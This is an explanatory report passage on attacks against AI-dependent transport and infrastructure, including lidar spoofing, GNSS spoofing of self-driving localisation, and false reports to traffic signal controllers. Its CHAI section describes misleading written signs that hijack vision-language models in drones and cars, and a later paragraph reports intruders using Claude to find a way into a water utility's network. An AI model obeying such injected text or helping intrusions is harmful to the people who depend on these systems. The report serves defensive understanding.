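With lidar A, the software detected the pedestrian every time at 20 to 40 metres without the attack and almost never with it. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop once it starts braking. If it detected the pedestrian at 20 metres and took half a second to begin braking, it would still be moving at almost 40 km/h when it reached them.

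At 20 to 30 metres, lidar B's software missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, so the attack's 50% success rate at that range is little evidence that it had any effect. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in success rate to their device, which sometimes failed to detect the lidar's light and so didn't fire. The attack clearly worked at longer distances, where the software normally found the pedestrian.

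In these runs, the team recorded what the lidar and its software detected, and no self-driving system controlled the car. To test how a self-driving system would react, they used a small research vehicle with an older lidar, running the open-source driving system Autoware. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at up to 5 km/h when attacked. In another test at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a wall that didn't exist and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

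Researchers have therefore tested attacks at high speed and attacks on cars under automatic control, but not the two together. Sato and colleagues think the crash would very likely happen at higher speeds too, but say their test site was too limited to try it. They also acknowledge that commercial robotaxis such as Waymo's may have their own protections. Before publishing, they informed companies that use lidar in highly automated cars.

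Someone who only wants to cause a crash could throw a rock, which is much cheaper than a device that tracks cars. Sato and colleagues reply that an attacker might specifically want to discredit self-driving services. The laser is also invisible to people, so a crash could look like a fault in the car.

Lidar attacks can also affect a car's estimate of its own position. Many self-driving vehicles locate themselves by matching lidar scans to a map or to earlier scans. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes real-world experiments in which attacks shifted this estimate by 4.2 metres or more for three popular algorithms. That is more than the width of a typical lane, so a car that relied on the estimate could steer into oncoming traffic even if it detected every object around it correctly. A follow-up, *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), presents an attack designed to depend less on the surroundings.

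### What a second sensor changes

Most robotaxis combine data from lidar, cameras and radar, a method called sensor fusion. How much this helps against attacks depends on how the system resolves disagreements between sensors. A 2025 review, *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, traces the steps from a hidden object to a collision. The conditions for a collision include that lidar dominates the fusion and that the attacker keeps the attack going close to the object with little interruption.

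Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian from the lidar 96% of the time, the unattacked camera misses the pedestrian 10% of the time, and the two sensors fail independently. If the car brakes when either sensor detects the pedestrian, it fails to brake in 9.6% of cases. If it brakes only when both do, it fails to brake in 96.4% of cases, which is worse than using the camera alone.

Under the first rule, a car brakes whenever either sensor detects something, so it will also brake for a false wall that only the lidar detects. Requiring both sensors to agree would prevent that, so carmakers face the same kind of choice as with remembered signs. They can weight the sensors differently depending on speed or light, because a camera, for example, is more likely to miss a pedestrian in dark clothing at night. But an attacker may then pick the conditions in which the car relies most on the sensor they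 can fool.

In the crash with the inflatable car, the vehicle detected obstacles by lidar, so the crash doesn't test any of this. It shows what can happen when no other data contradicts the lidar. A robotaxi with several working cameras might well have stopped.

### Signs that give orders

Some newer driving and drone systems use vision-language models, whose general knowledge is meant to help in situations that are rare in the training data. Writing in the scene can mislead these systems, as it can in surveillance. In *CHAI* ("command hijacking against embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put misleading signs where such systems would see them. Their method searches for effective wording, then uses another model to help turn the words into a visual sign.

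Researchers tested the CHAI attack on systems for emergency drone landing, autonomous driving and tracking objects from the air, and on a small set-up with a real robotic vehicle. It consistently did better than earlier attacks. The robotic vehicle shows that the attack can work outside a computer, but it is a research platform, and none of the four systems was a production car.

A drone making an emergency landing might choose a crowded roof because a sign there calls it a safe landing area. A conventional sign reader is much less exposed to such wording because it can't interpret sentences. It can only choose among the sign types it has learned, so it might still mistake an unfamiliar board for a speed limit sign.

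Written signs also avoid much of the problem that Lu and colleagues identified in 2017. Large letters are meant to be legible from a distance and at an angle, whereas a computed texture can lose its effect when the camera moves back by a metre. But people can read the letters too, so a passer-by may notice a strange instruction and take the sign down. A separate system that brakes for obstacles without reading text can also limit the sign's effect, so a sign with an instruction to keep going shouldn't make the car hit a pedestrian.

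The results of sign-recognition tests are harder to interpret for end-to-end driving models, which turn camera images directly into steering and speed. Such a model may have no separate component that identifies a sign and stores its position, so it may lack both the protection that memory gives against hidden signs and the vulnerability to false signs that memory creates. To find out, a tester would have to measure whether the car stops, because checking which sign the car displays wouldn't settle the question.

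## Can traffic control and navigation be misled?

Some traffic-signal controllers and most navigation systems rely on position data received by radio. An attacker can falsify this data without touching anything on the road, whereas an altered sign or a laser has to be within view of the car it is meant to fool. In simulations, false vehicle reports have caused a traffic jam at a junction, and false satellite signals have pushed a self-driving car out of its lane. Ships and aircraft already receive false satellite signals regularly, usually because of wars that do not involve them.

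### How a junction uses reported positions

In a connected-vehicle system, cars broadcast their location and speed, and a computer at the junction uses these reports to plan the green lights. The US Department of Transportation sponsored one such system, I-SIG, which cut total delay by 26.6% in tests at real junctions in Arizona and California. I-SIG estimates when each car will reach the stop line and searches for the signal plan with the least delay. It doesn't learn from data, but controllers that do can use the same kind of reports, so false reports can mislead them too.

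Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, simulated an attack on I-SIG, a system that uses data from connected vehicles to control traffic signals. False reports from a single car raised total delay by up to 68.1%. Because I-SIG otherwise cuts delay by 26.6%, the attack left drivers with up to 23.4% more delay than they would have had without the system (0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234). Digital signatures don't stop the attack, because a signature proves who sent a message but not that the position in it is true.

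This is a large effect for one car at a junction that typically handles more than 100. The roadside computer has only a few seconds to plan, so the developers limited how far ahead it plans. Within that limit, the planner prioritises serving every car over minimising delay. Suppose each light turns green only once in the plan. If a false report puts a car 40 seconds away, the planner has to keep that car's light green long enough to serve it, while real drivers wait.

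A faster computer could fix that, but Chen and colleagues found a second weakness. Until about 95% of cars have the radios, which could take 25 to 30 years, I-SIG has to estimate where the other cars are from the reports it receives, so false reports distort the estimate. In the team's simulation of a real junction, based on traffic counts from an hour of video, left-turn queues spilled over and blocked whole approaches. During the jam, 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

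The signal hardware still enforces minimum and maximum green times, and the harm in these tests was delay, not collisions. The researchers recommended checking reports against sensors that the road authority controls. Shen, Wan and colleagues later worked on such a detector in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*. It also checks for violations of patterns that real traffic follows.

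### Signal controllers trained by reinforcement learning

A traffic signal controller can also learn its timings by trial and error in a simulator, as the grid-switching agents do. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) simulated 493 cars on Monaco's road network, which has 30 junctions with signals. Thirty of the cars colluded, and each could report itself as up to ten cars. They learned when to send false reports without knowing the controllers' rules. Their average wait fell from 15.3 seconds to 1.2, while the other cars' average wait rose from 25 seconds to 41.

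Learning a better strategy added little, since colluding cars that always claimed to be ten cars waited 2.0 seconds. Qu and colleagues also estimate that learning the better strategy might take at least a year on real roads, so the fixed false claim is the more realistic threat.

*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) reports a similar result with a single attacker at a simulated junction in Cologne. The controller receives the length of each queue and the waiting time of the car at the front. The attacker can only add false cars to the two lanes of one approach road. The table gives the average wait across the network.

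| How the attacker chose the false reports | Up to 10 false cars per lane | Up to 20 false cars per lane |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Random numbers | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Copy of the controller, trained on one approach | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Copy of the controller, trained on all approaches | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
| Always the maximum | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |

Always reporting the maximum requires no knowledge of the controller, and it did at least as much damage as the attacks that used a copy. In a separate comparison, full access to the model hardly helped either (17.0 seconds against 16.4). The only useful false report here is a longer queue, so an attacker has almost nothing to learn. Keeping the model secret would therefore give the junction very little protection.

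With ten false cars per lane, the average wait on the attacker's road fell from 2.2 seconds to 1.7, while on the other approaches it rose from 3.2 to 14.8. The controller gave the attacker's road a green light 66% of the time, up from 46%.

Even under the worst attack in the table, drivers waited less on average than the 38.9 seconds they waited under fixed-time signals in the same simulation. A city that detected the attack and switched to that fixed plan would have made the average wait longer. A better fixed plan might avoid this, but operators should test the fallback before relying on it.

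The attacker would also need several false identities, or control of a device that reports the queue for the whole approach. Saleh and colleagues don't claim that a driver can make one authenticated car appear to be ten or twenty. A camera above the junction would show that the extra cars weren't there.

Neither study tested a controller in service. In 2021 Qu and colleagues expected large-scale use of reinforcement learning in traffic signals "in the near future". They cited Alibaba's City Brain, which manages traffic in more than 20 Chinese cities, as a sign of demand for adaptive control, but didn't describe it as a reinforcement-learning system. Google's Green Light, already in use, leaves the decision to city engineers. The results are most useful to a city choosing a new controller, which can still decide which data to trust.

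### How a self-driving car works out where it is

A robotaxi must determine its position to within centimetres to stay in its lane. It usually combines position readings from a satellite receiver, measurements of acceleration and turning from inertial sensors, and software that matches lidar scans to a stored map. In Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, the satellite receiver delivers data about once a second, the inertial sensors about 200 times and the lidar matching about 5 times. Each source can compensate for errors in the others, since buildings reflect satellite signals and heavy rain or an outdated map can disrupt lidar matching.

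Most systems fuse the data with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the car's position from the inertial data, then corrects the prediction with each satellite or lidar measurement. In one dimension, the correction is:

new estimate = *x* + *K*(*z* − *x*), where *K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *x* is the predicted position and *z* the measured one. *P* and *R* are the variances of the prediction and the measurement, so a large *P* means the prediction is uncertain and the filter moves its estimate further towards the measurement. A common safeguard treats a measurement as an outlier if (*z* − *x*)² / (*P* + *R*) is greater than 3.84.

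Suppose the satellite position has a standard error of 10 centimetres. If the prediction is much more certain than that, with *P* a ninth of *R*, then *K* is 0.1 and the filter accepts false positions up to 21 centimetres from the predicted position. The largest of these moves the estimate by 2 centimetres, which the next few lidar readings can correct. A less certain prediction makes the filter accept larger errors and give them more weight. If *P* equals *R*, *K* is 0.5 and the limit is 28 centimetres, so one false position can move the estimate by 14 centimetres.

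### Pulling the estimate away

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) searched ten-second stretches of a real recording for the sequence of false satellite positions that would most distort the position estimate from Apollo's filter. In 71% of the stretches, even the worst sequence moved the estimate by less than half a metre, so fusion usually protects the car. In 14%, though, the error grew exponentially and passed two metres.

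The researchers call this the take-over effect. It happens when both the filter's estimate and the lidar matching are uncertain, so the lidar only partly corrects the first false position. The next false position can then be slightly further away and still pass the outlier test. Eventually the estimate is so far off that the genuine lidar readings fail the test, and the filter rejects the one source that could have corrected the estimate.

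An attacker can't see when the filter's position estimate is uncertain, so the team's attack keeps the false offset small until the car begins to drift in its lane, then increases it quickly. The car drifts in the opposite direction to the false offset, because software that places the car too far right steers it left. Apollo's obstacle detection doesn't prevent this, since it detects things to avoid, while the navigation software handles lane position.

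Across six recordings of real drives, an attack lasting up to two minutes shifted the position estimate enough that the car would have left the road in at least 97% of attempts and entered the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. These figures use the settings that worked best on each recording. With settings chosen from other recordings, the averages fell to 84.2% and 80.7%, which are better guides to what a real attacker could expect.

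Shen and colleagues also ran the complete Apollo system in a driving simulator, where the car hit a barrier and a stop sign. They didn't try the attack on a real self-driving car, citing cost and the laws on satellite spoofing, and they don't know whether Waymo's navigation has the same weakness. The attacker would have to follow the car and track its position almost as precisely as the car does. According to Synced (2021), the team told 29 companies about the problem before publication; 17 had begun to investigate and one was working on a fix.

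### What later work found

Self-driving cars can detect the drift by using their cameras to track the lane markings. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested a method that compares the fused position with the markings and stops the car in its lane when the two don't match. On recorded drives, the method detected every attack with no false alarms. On a full-size test vehicle, it stopped the car in the middle of the lane. Without it, the vehicle left the lane and the researchers had to stop it by hand.

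The method can't work where there are no markings, such as in the middle of a junction. This gap is hard to exploit because the attacker can't choose when the take-over happens. Of the 1,813 points in the recordings at which an attack could begin, only 15 led to a successful attack on unmarked road. The researchers left out attackers who deceive the lane camera at the same time. Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous in itself.

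Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ghost Navigator*, revisited the attack with cars moving in different ways, including pulling away from a standstill and accelerating out of a turn. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) warns that a spoofer can evade fusion filters by keeping the false route consistent with the car's real movements and the road map. This resembles false data injection in power grids, where false readings that agree with one another pass the residual test. A receiver with several antennas can check the direction each signal comes from, but many vehicles lack the hardware.

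Lidar is also an imperfect check, because attackers can use lasers to shift the position that some cars calculate from it. *D-SLAMSpoof* presents one such attack and a defence that uses ordinary onboard sensors, and reports that the defence detected the resulting position errors with more than 90% accuracy.

### False positions at sea and in the air

On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel began striking Iran, the navigation systems of ships in nearby waters wrongly showed them at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. Hunt (2026), in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, cites an estimate by the shipping intelligence firm Windward that the interference disrupted more than 1,100 commercial ships that day. Militaries jam and spoof satellite signals to divert drones and missiles, and the ships were not the target. Another firm, Lloyd's List Intelligence,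 counted 1,735 incidents on 655 ships up to 3 March. The two firms are evidently counting different things, since Lloyd's reported fewer ships over a longer period.

The fault in this case was in the satellite positions and did not require an AI component. Ships also broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to help avoid collisions. Kassas explains in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* that a spoofed ship passes its false position to nearby vessels, shore authorities, insurers and tracking services. A model that predicted shipping traffic from AIS would receive the same false positions, but the incident didn't test one.

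Interference is common in aviation too. The International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 events between January 2023 and September 2024, or nearly 60 a day, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. Gaur, in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*, reports that maritime jamming reached its highest recorded concentration in early 2026. Interference also happens far from war zones. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, describe a night in January when seven ships approaching Long Beach made radio calls.

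Accidents are much rarer than incidents. In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, the head of the Royal Institute of Navigation attributes two groundings and one collision in 2025 to interference, which together cost about $100 million. Crews can often notice that something is wrong, and pilots can fall back on other instruments. A robotaxi has no crew, but its filter would also reject a sudden jump to an airport and continue using lidar and inertial data. The events at sea therefore show that false satellite signals are common, but they do not show that anyone outside a laboratory can make the small, precise changes that the attack on Apollo requires.

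### One sender and many victims

An altered sign affects only the cars that pass it, and the roadside laser had to follow one car at a time. A satellite spoofer can reach hundreds of ships from far away, and one false queue delays everyone else at the junction. But receivers that lock onto the same false signals all calculate roughly the same position, so a broadcast that makes a whole fleet appear to be at an airport can't also push each of a hundred cars half a metre out of its own lane. To steer a particular car, the attacker still has to stay close to it.

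A robotaxi that suspects its position is false can reasonably stop in its lane. But if wide interference made every robotaxi in a district stop at once, a single transmitter could block the roads, including for ambulances. Fleet operators therefore need cars that can keep driving without satellite positions, at least to a safe place to park.

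## Do attackers need to touch the model at all?

Published investigations of attacks on power plants, camera networks and transport companies rarely mention an AI component. When one is present, the attackers may want to change its output or get in through it, or it may just be on a system that they reach by other means.

### The attacks on Polish wind, solar and heat plants

On 29 December 2025, during a spell of cold and snowstorms, attackers sabotaged at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The same day, they tried to wipe the computers of a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, says that each farm had a firewall that anyone could reach over the internet and that required only a password to log in. Behind it, much of the equipment still had its factory passwords. The attackers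 used those passwords to disable the controllers that connect each farm to the local grid company.

The grid companies could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating. Even losing the output of all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time, according to CERT Polska. At the heat plant, security software detected malware altering decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 machines. Where an operator's workstation at a farm had its own password instead of the default, the attackers failed to guess it and the machine survived.

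CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how the attackers also got from one of the wind farms to a smaller heat plant, which serves about 50,000 residents. Both sites used a private mobile data network that the grid company managed, and its settings let any device contact any other. The attackers found a controller at the heat plant that used a factory password and spent a week exploring the plant's network. They then shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Staff restarted the plant quickly enough that no customer lost heat or electricity.

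Neither report mentions an AI system at any of the victims. If a grid company had a model that forecast the farms' output from live readings, the model would have lost those readings, though it was not the target. CERT Polska identified only one use of AI, and it was by the attackers. A language model had probably written part of the file-wiping script they used against a manufacturer that day. That part was apparently meant to be faster than overwriting whole files, but it was much slower.

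Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska blames a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos blame a different group with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026). The methods were ordinary. Respondents to the SANS survey of industrial security most often reported ransomware and compromised logins shared between office and industrial systems (31% each), according to Infosecurity Magazine.

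### Hacked and exposed cameras

In March 2021, hackers used an administrator's access to reach about 150,000 cameras in places such as hospitals, schools and jails. The cameras were from Verkada, an American company that manages its customers' cameras through the cloud. The hackers had broad access, but Verkada later said they had taken video or images from fewer than 100 customers. Verkada also sold tools for searching footage by a person's appearance. An intruder with the right account can use such tools as the owner does, without having to fool them.

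In wartime, attackers seek access to cameras for the video itself, which they can use without touching any AI on the cameras. American, British and other agencies said in May 2025 that Russian military intelligence had targeted cameras at border crossings, military sites and railway stations to track aid shipments to Ukraine. In the same campaign, the hackers broke into logistics and transport companies for information about shipments. The following month, a former Israeli cybersecurity official said that Iran was trying to connect to private cameras in Israel to see where its missiles had landed.

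The news site 404 Media reported in December 2025 that at least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras were open to anyone on the internet. These cameras can automatically zoom in on people and follow them. Visitors could watch live video, download recordings and change settings without a password. Flock called this a limited misconfiguration on a very small number of devices and said it had fixed the problem. Weeks earlier, Benn Jordan and other researchers had publicised flaws in the company's licence plate readers. Flock replied that exploiting them required physical access and detailed knowledge of the device.

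Journalists and researchers showed what an outsider could do with Flock's cameras, but neither report established that a criminal had done it. Again, the outsider didn't need to attack the AI, though it made the exposure worse by picking out people for whoever was watching. Someone who can change a camera's settings may also be able to point it at the sky, which would hide a person far more reliably than a patterned shirt.

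### Airlines and airports

In July 2025 Aeroflot cancelled dozens of flights after hackers broke into its computer systems. Two months later, ransomware hit check-in and boarding software from the American supplier Collins Aerospace and disrupted Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports at the same time. Staff had to check in passengers by hand.

AI had no reported role in either case, and neither set of attackers took control of an aircraft or a road vehicle. An airline's office systems also differ greatly from a robotaxi's brakes, so these cases provide little evidence about how someone would attack a self-driving car. They do show that attackers can stop a transport service without accessing the systems that steer its vehicles.

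### What suppliers can do, and what they have done

Makers of solar inverters, cameras and buses often keep a remote connection to their products to install updates and diagnose faults. An intruder who takes over the maker's systems may be able to use the same connection. Evidence that such access exists is very different from evidence of sabotage, although public debate tends to treat the access as proof of sabotage.

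| Equipment or service | Capability shown | Abuse shown |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made solar inverters | Some contained undocumented communication devices, according to unnamed sources quoted by Reuters in May 2025 | None through those devices |
| Yutong electric buses in Norway | The maker could reach each bus remotely and, in theory, stop it | None |
| Hikvision cameras | A flaw disclosed in 2021 let outsiders take control of many models | Hackers exploited the flaw; no public proof that the maker did |
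| Private mobile network in Poland | A device at one site could contact devices at others | Attackers crossed from a wind farm to a heat plant |

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Reuters reported that some inverters contained undocumented devices, including cellular radios, but could not establish how many. The radios might be hidden access points or ordinary parts that the manufacturers failed to document. Reuters also reported that someone in China had remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers. The shutdowns are better evidence of the risk than the unexplained radios, although they don't show a plan to attack the grid.

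Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo area, ran a more careful test in 2025. It took a new Chinese Yutong bus and an older Dutch VDL bus inside a mountain, where outside signals could not reach them. Yutong had remote access to its bus for software updates and diagnostics, including access to the battery and power control system, while the VDL bus could not receive updates remotely. The Yutong bus's cameras were not connected to the internet. Ruter found that Yutong could disable a bus but saw no sign that it had tried. Yutong said it followed local law and used the vehicle data for maintenance and improvements.

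Governments have mostly responded by restricting suppliers from particular countries. In November 2022 the United States barred new approvals of Hikvision and Dahua cameras for public safety and infrastructure surveillance, and Britain told departments to stop installing cameras from companies subject to China's intelligence law at sensitive sites. The US connected-vehicle rule, issued in January 2025, applies more directly to AI. It bans cars with automated-driving or connectivity software linked to China or Russia from model year 2027, and cars with connectivity hardware linked to either country from model year 2030. The rule covers only passenger vehicles, so it doesn't apply to city buses like Ruter's.

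A ban removes one government's possible influence over a supplier, but it doesn't test whether the replacement is secure. Much of the equipment that failed in Poland came from companies such as Siemens, Hitachi and the Polish firm Mikronika, so a ban on Chinese suppliers would not have changed its factory passwords.

### How one supplier can make many systems fail together

Dragos's chief executive, Robert Lee, told a press briefing in November 2026 that until about 2021 infrastructure differed so much between countries and industries that attackers had to design each destructive attack separately (Head Topics, *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも 元米軍のセキュリティ専門家が警鐘*). Substations in Washington and Tokyo, for example, used different equipment and communication methods. As operators standardise, the same attack can work in more places.

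Attackers who can corrupt a shared update channel don't even need to break into each site. Suppose 30 sites each have an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day. The chance that they all fail on the same day is 0.01³⁰, which is effectively zero. If they all install updates from one server, and there is a 0.1% chance that someone corrupts that day's update, the chance that they all fail together is at least 0.1%, and making each site more reliable does not reduce this risk.

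The damage also depends on how much generating capacity the attackers can reach. The continental European grid keeps enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts. A million home solar systems producing 5 kilowatts each supply 5,000 megawatts, so one bad command to all their inverters on a sunny day could cause a loss greater than the reserve can cover. The Polish attackers reached too few farms to cause a loss that large.

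A shared model can cause a less obvious kind of common-mode failure. Suppose 16 utilities forecast demand separately, and each forecast has a typical error (standard deviation) of 100 megawatts. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error of the total is 100 × √16, or 400 megawatts. If every utility uses the same model and the errors are identical, the typical error of the total is 1,600 megawatts. Reserves based on the smaller figure would then be too low, whether an attacker had corrupted the model or its training data were out of date.

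Shared channels also deliver repairs, so cutting them all would leave old flaws in place. Many operators also could not manage without their suppliers for long. Help Net Security reports that 58% of respondents to the SANS survey said they would be unable to operate within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared, and only 10% said they could continue indefinitely.

### What AI has changed for attackers

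In August 2026, five American agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens controllers in energy, water and other sectors. Their warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), says that AI greatly reduces the expertise and time such work requires. The attackers disguised their scripts as monitoring tools and looked for controllers that were exposed to the internet, out of date or poorly protected by passwords.

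The agencies believe the attackers were gathering information, testing their tools and preparing to disrupt equipment later. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, a summary from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University, also describes mainly reconnaissance and testing, not confirmed destruction. The agencies did not list transport among the most targeted sectors.

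Lee gave a more specific example at his briefing. In January 2026, intruders in a Mexican water utility's office network used Anthropic's model Claude to explore it. Claude found equipment connected to the water control system, along with a login page protected only by a password, which it identified as a possible way in. Head Topics mentions no damage to the water supply. Claude helped the intruders understand an unfamiliar network, which can take people a long time. The Polish attackers spent a week on the smaller heat plant and still failed to connect to some of its motor drives, probably because they had not studied them well enough.

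The SANS survey on AI threats supports the same conclusion. According to Help Net Security, attackers mostly used the same entry points as the year before, but worked faster and were harder to notice. One in five respondents had encountered deepfakes aimed at plant staff. Such deepfakes are a serious problem where staff approve after-hours remote access by phone because they recognise the caller's voice.

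In the same survey, 58% of respondents said they had seen malware that adapts to avoid detection. This figure is better read as a measure of concern than as a count of attacks. Only 18% were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an attack that used AI, and people who doubt their detection tools can't reliably say how often such malware reached them.

The OT Cyber Coalition's November report treats AI-assisted attacks as an established threat. According to The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, its mostly familiar remedies include safer product design, protection for old equipment that operators can't patch, and money for smaller operators. These would also help against a human attacker, which makes sense if AI mainly speeds up the exploitation of old weaknesses.

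### Why attacks on models might go unseen

An attack can easily pass for an accident, as one did at the smaller Polish heat plant. Maintenance was under way when the turbine stopped, so the company blamed a contractor's mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of similar events elsewhere. By then, staff had deleted the logs by restoring the controllers to their factory settings to get the plant running. A wrong forecast would raise even less suspicion than a stopped turbine, because forecasts are often wrong.

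Sometimes the records needed to trace an intrusion were never kept. In May 2025 intruders stole login details from an American utility and used them to move through its network. Responders could not tell whether the intruders had reached the OT systems, because too little data had been collected from the neighbouring networks, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026). Defences for AI tools are also largely untested. Just over a third of respondents to the Nozomi Networks survey had controls against manipulation of their models, and only 7.6% said testing had made them very confident in those controls.

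The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and misuse, does not consistently record where an incident came from or whom it targeted, according to *A Global Analysis of Cyber Threats to the Energy Sector* (Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2025). A researcher would have to work out from each description whether anyone had attacked a model at all.

Better evidence would have to come from the operators. If a utility saved the weather data that its forecasting model received, investigators could compare them with the weather service's own records. A mismatch would suggest tampering or a transmission fault. Investigators could then run a copy of the model on the altered data and on the original data with random changes of the same size. If the altered data caused a much larger error, someone had probably designed them to mislead the model. A model file that differed from the supplier's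 signed copy, or a copy of the model among an attacker's tools, would point to tampering with the model itself.

Poor detection can hide a few attacks but probably not hundreds. Suppose investigators recognise one in ten attacks on models. The chance of missing every attack would be about 35% (0.9¹⁰) if there had been 10, and about 1.5% if there had been 40. The real detection rate is unknown and could be much lower, particularly if nobody saves the models' inputs.

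Intruders who can already control equipment might still distort a forecast if they wanted the damage to look natural. Others might be able to alter the weather data but not reach the controls. Attackers are also learning more about how plants work. Dragos says that several state-linked groups spent part of 2025 collecting configuration and alarm files from industrial companies. The most likely purpose is direct sabotage, but similar files from a grid company could give attackers the knowledge they need for false data injection.

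People do attack models when the model blocks what they want to do, as with the phishing detector and the identity checks at ID.me. Police cameras resemble those cases more than power stations do, because a person on a watchlist has a reason to fool the face matcher and usually can't log in to the network. Researchers could find the altered phishing pages because the detector kept its uncertain cases. A camera system that discards every detection below its threshold would keep no record of a successful disguise.

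## How much harm comes without an attacker?

Cameras have raised alarms over harmless objects, dozens of robotaxis have stopped in traffic, and forecasts have missed unusual weather, all without any sign of an attacker. These failures are much better documented than attacks on models, because the people affected notice them and officials demand an explanation. People disagree about whether a security framework should cover them.

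### Why most alarms about rare threats are false

Suppose 200,000 people walk past a camera every day and one of them is a real threat. The software never misses a threat, and it wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless people. It still raises about 200 false alarms a day (199,999 × 0.001) for one true one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is:

1 / (1 + 200) ≈ 0.5%

The software classifies 99.9% of people correctly, but 99.5% of its alarms are false because real threats are so rare (a low base rate). If each alarm takes three minutes to check, 200 alarms a day take ten hours of staff time. The false-positive rate would have to fall to one in 200,000 for there to be only one false alarm for each true one. Raising the threshold that far would probably make the software miss real threats.

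France tested software of this kind around the 2024 Paris Olympics, under a law that allowed it to look for predefined events such as abandoned bags, fires and crowd surges but not to recognise faces. In early 2025, an official evaluation committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux reported that the software did fairly well at spotting people in closed areas and traffic going the wrong way, but badly at spotting fires and people who had fallen. On the railway operator SNCF's cameras, it raised 270 alerts for abandoned objects, of which 62% were false and only 21 were relevant. Staff could easily dismiss false alerts by looking at a screen.

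A false alarm does far more harm when armed police respond to it. On 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old student, Taki Allen, who had been holding a bag of crisps. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed him and searched him. The school district's security staff had already reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal still reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support. The supplier, Omnilert, said the process had "functioned as intended", since the software's role was to pass a possible threat to people for a decision. That describes the software's role fairly, but omits that the cancellation failed to stop the response. A rule against calling the police until a reviewer confirms the alert would have prevented this response, and a better detector would make false alarms rarer.

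### Misidentification by face recognition

The base-rate problem is milder for live face recognition in London. The Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 its cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and raised about 2,000 alerts, only 10 of them false. At that rate, 200,000 passers-by would produce fewer than one false alarm. Genuine matches were common, at roughly one for every 1,500 faces, because the watchlists were long and the police chose where to put the cameras. The figures don't show how many wanted people walked past without an alert.

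Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure a difference in error rates, but the National Physical Laboratory found one in a larger test of another British system, the tool that police use to search the national database of custody photographs. In results published in December 2025, the tool's false-positive rate at one setting was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

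When police run a face-recognition search on a photograph after a crime, officers have plenty of time to check the result, but some don't. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that American police had wrongfully arrested at least eight people after face-recognition matches, in several cases without taking basic steps such as checking an alibi.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions, some in the middle, with their hazard lights flashing.

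Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. Sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. With so many signals out at once, the requests came faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road for a reply. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

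The company has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If all 70 are on duty and each request takes two minutes, they can handle 35 requests a minute. If 45 arrive every minute for half an hour, 300 cars will be waiting by the end, and the last will wait more than eight minutes. The same staff could handle 30 requests a minute all day. Stopped cars also made the queue worse by blocking others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, observed that robotaxis were obstructing one another, which is hard to resolve when the car's software and the remote staff treat each vehicle separately.

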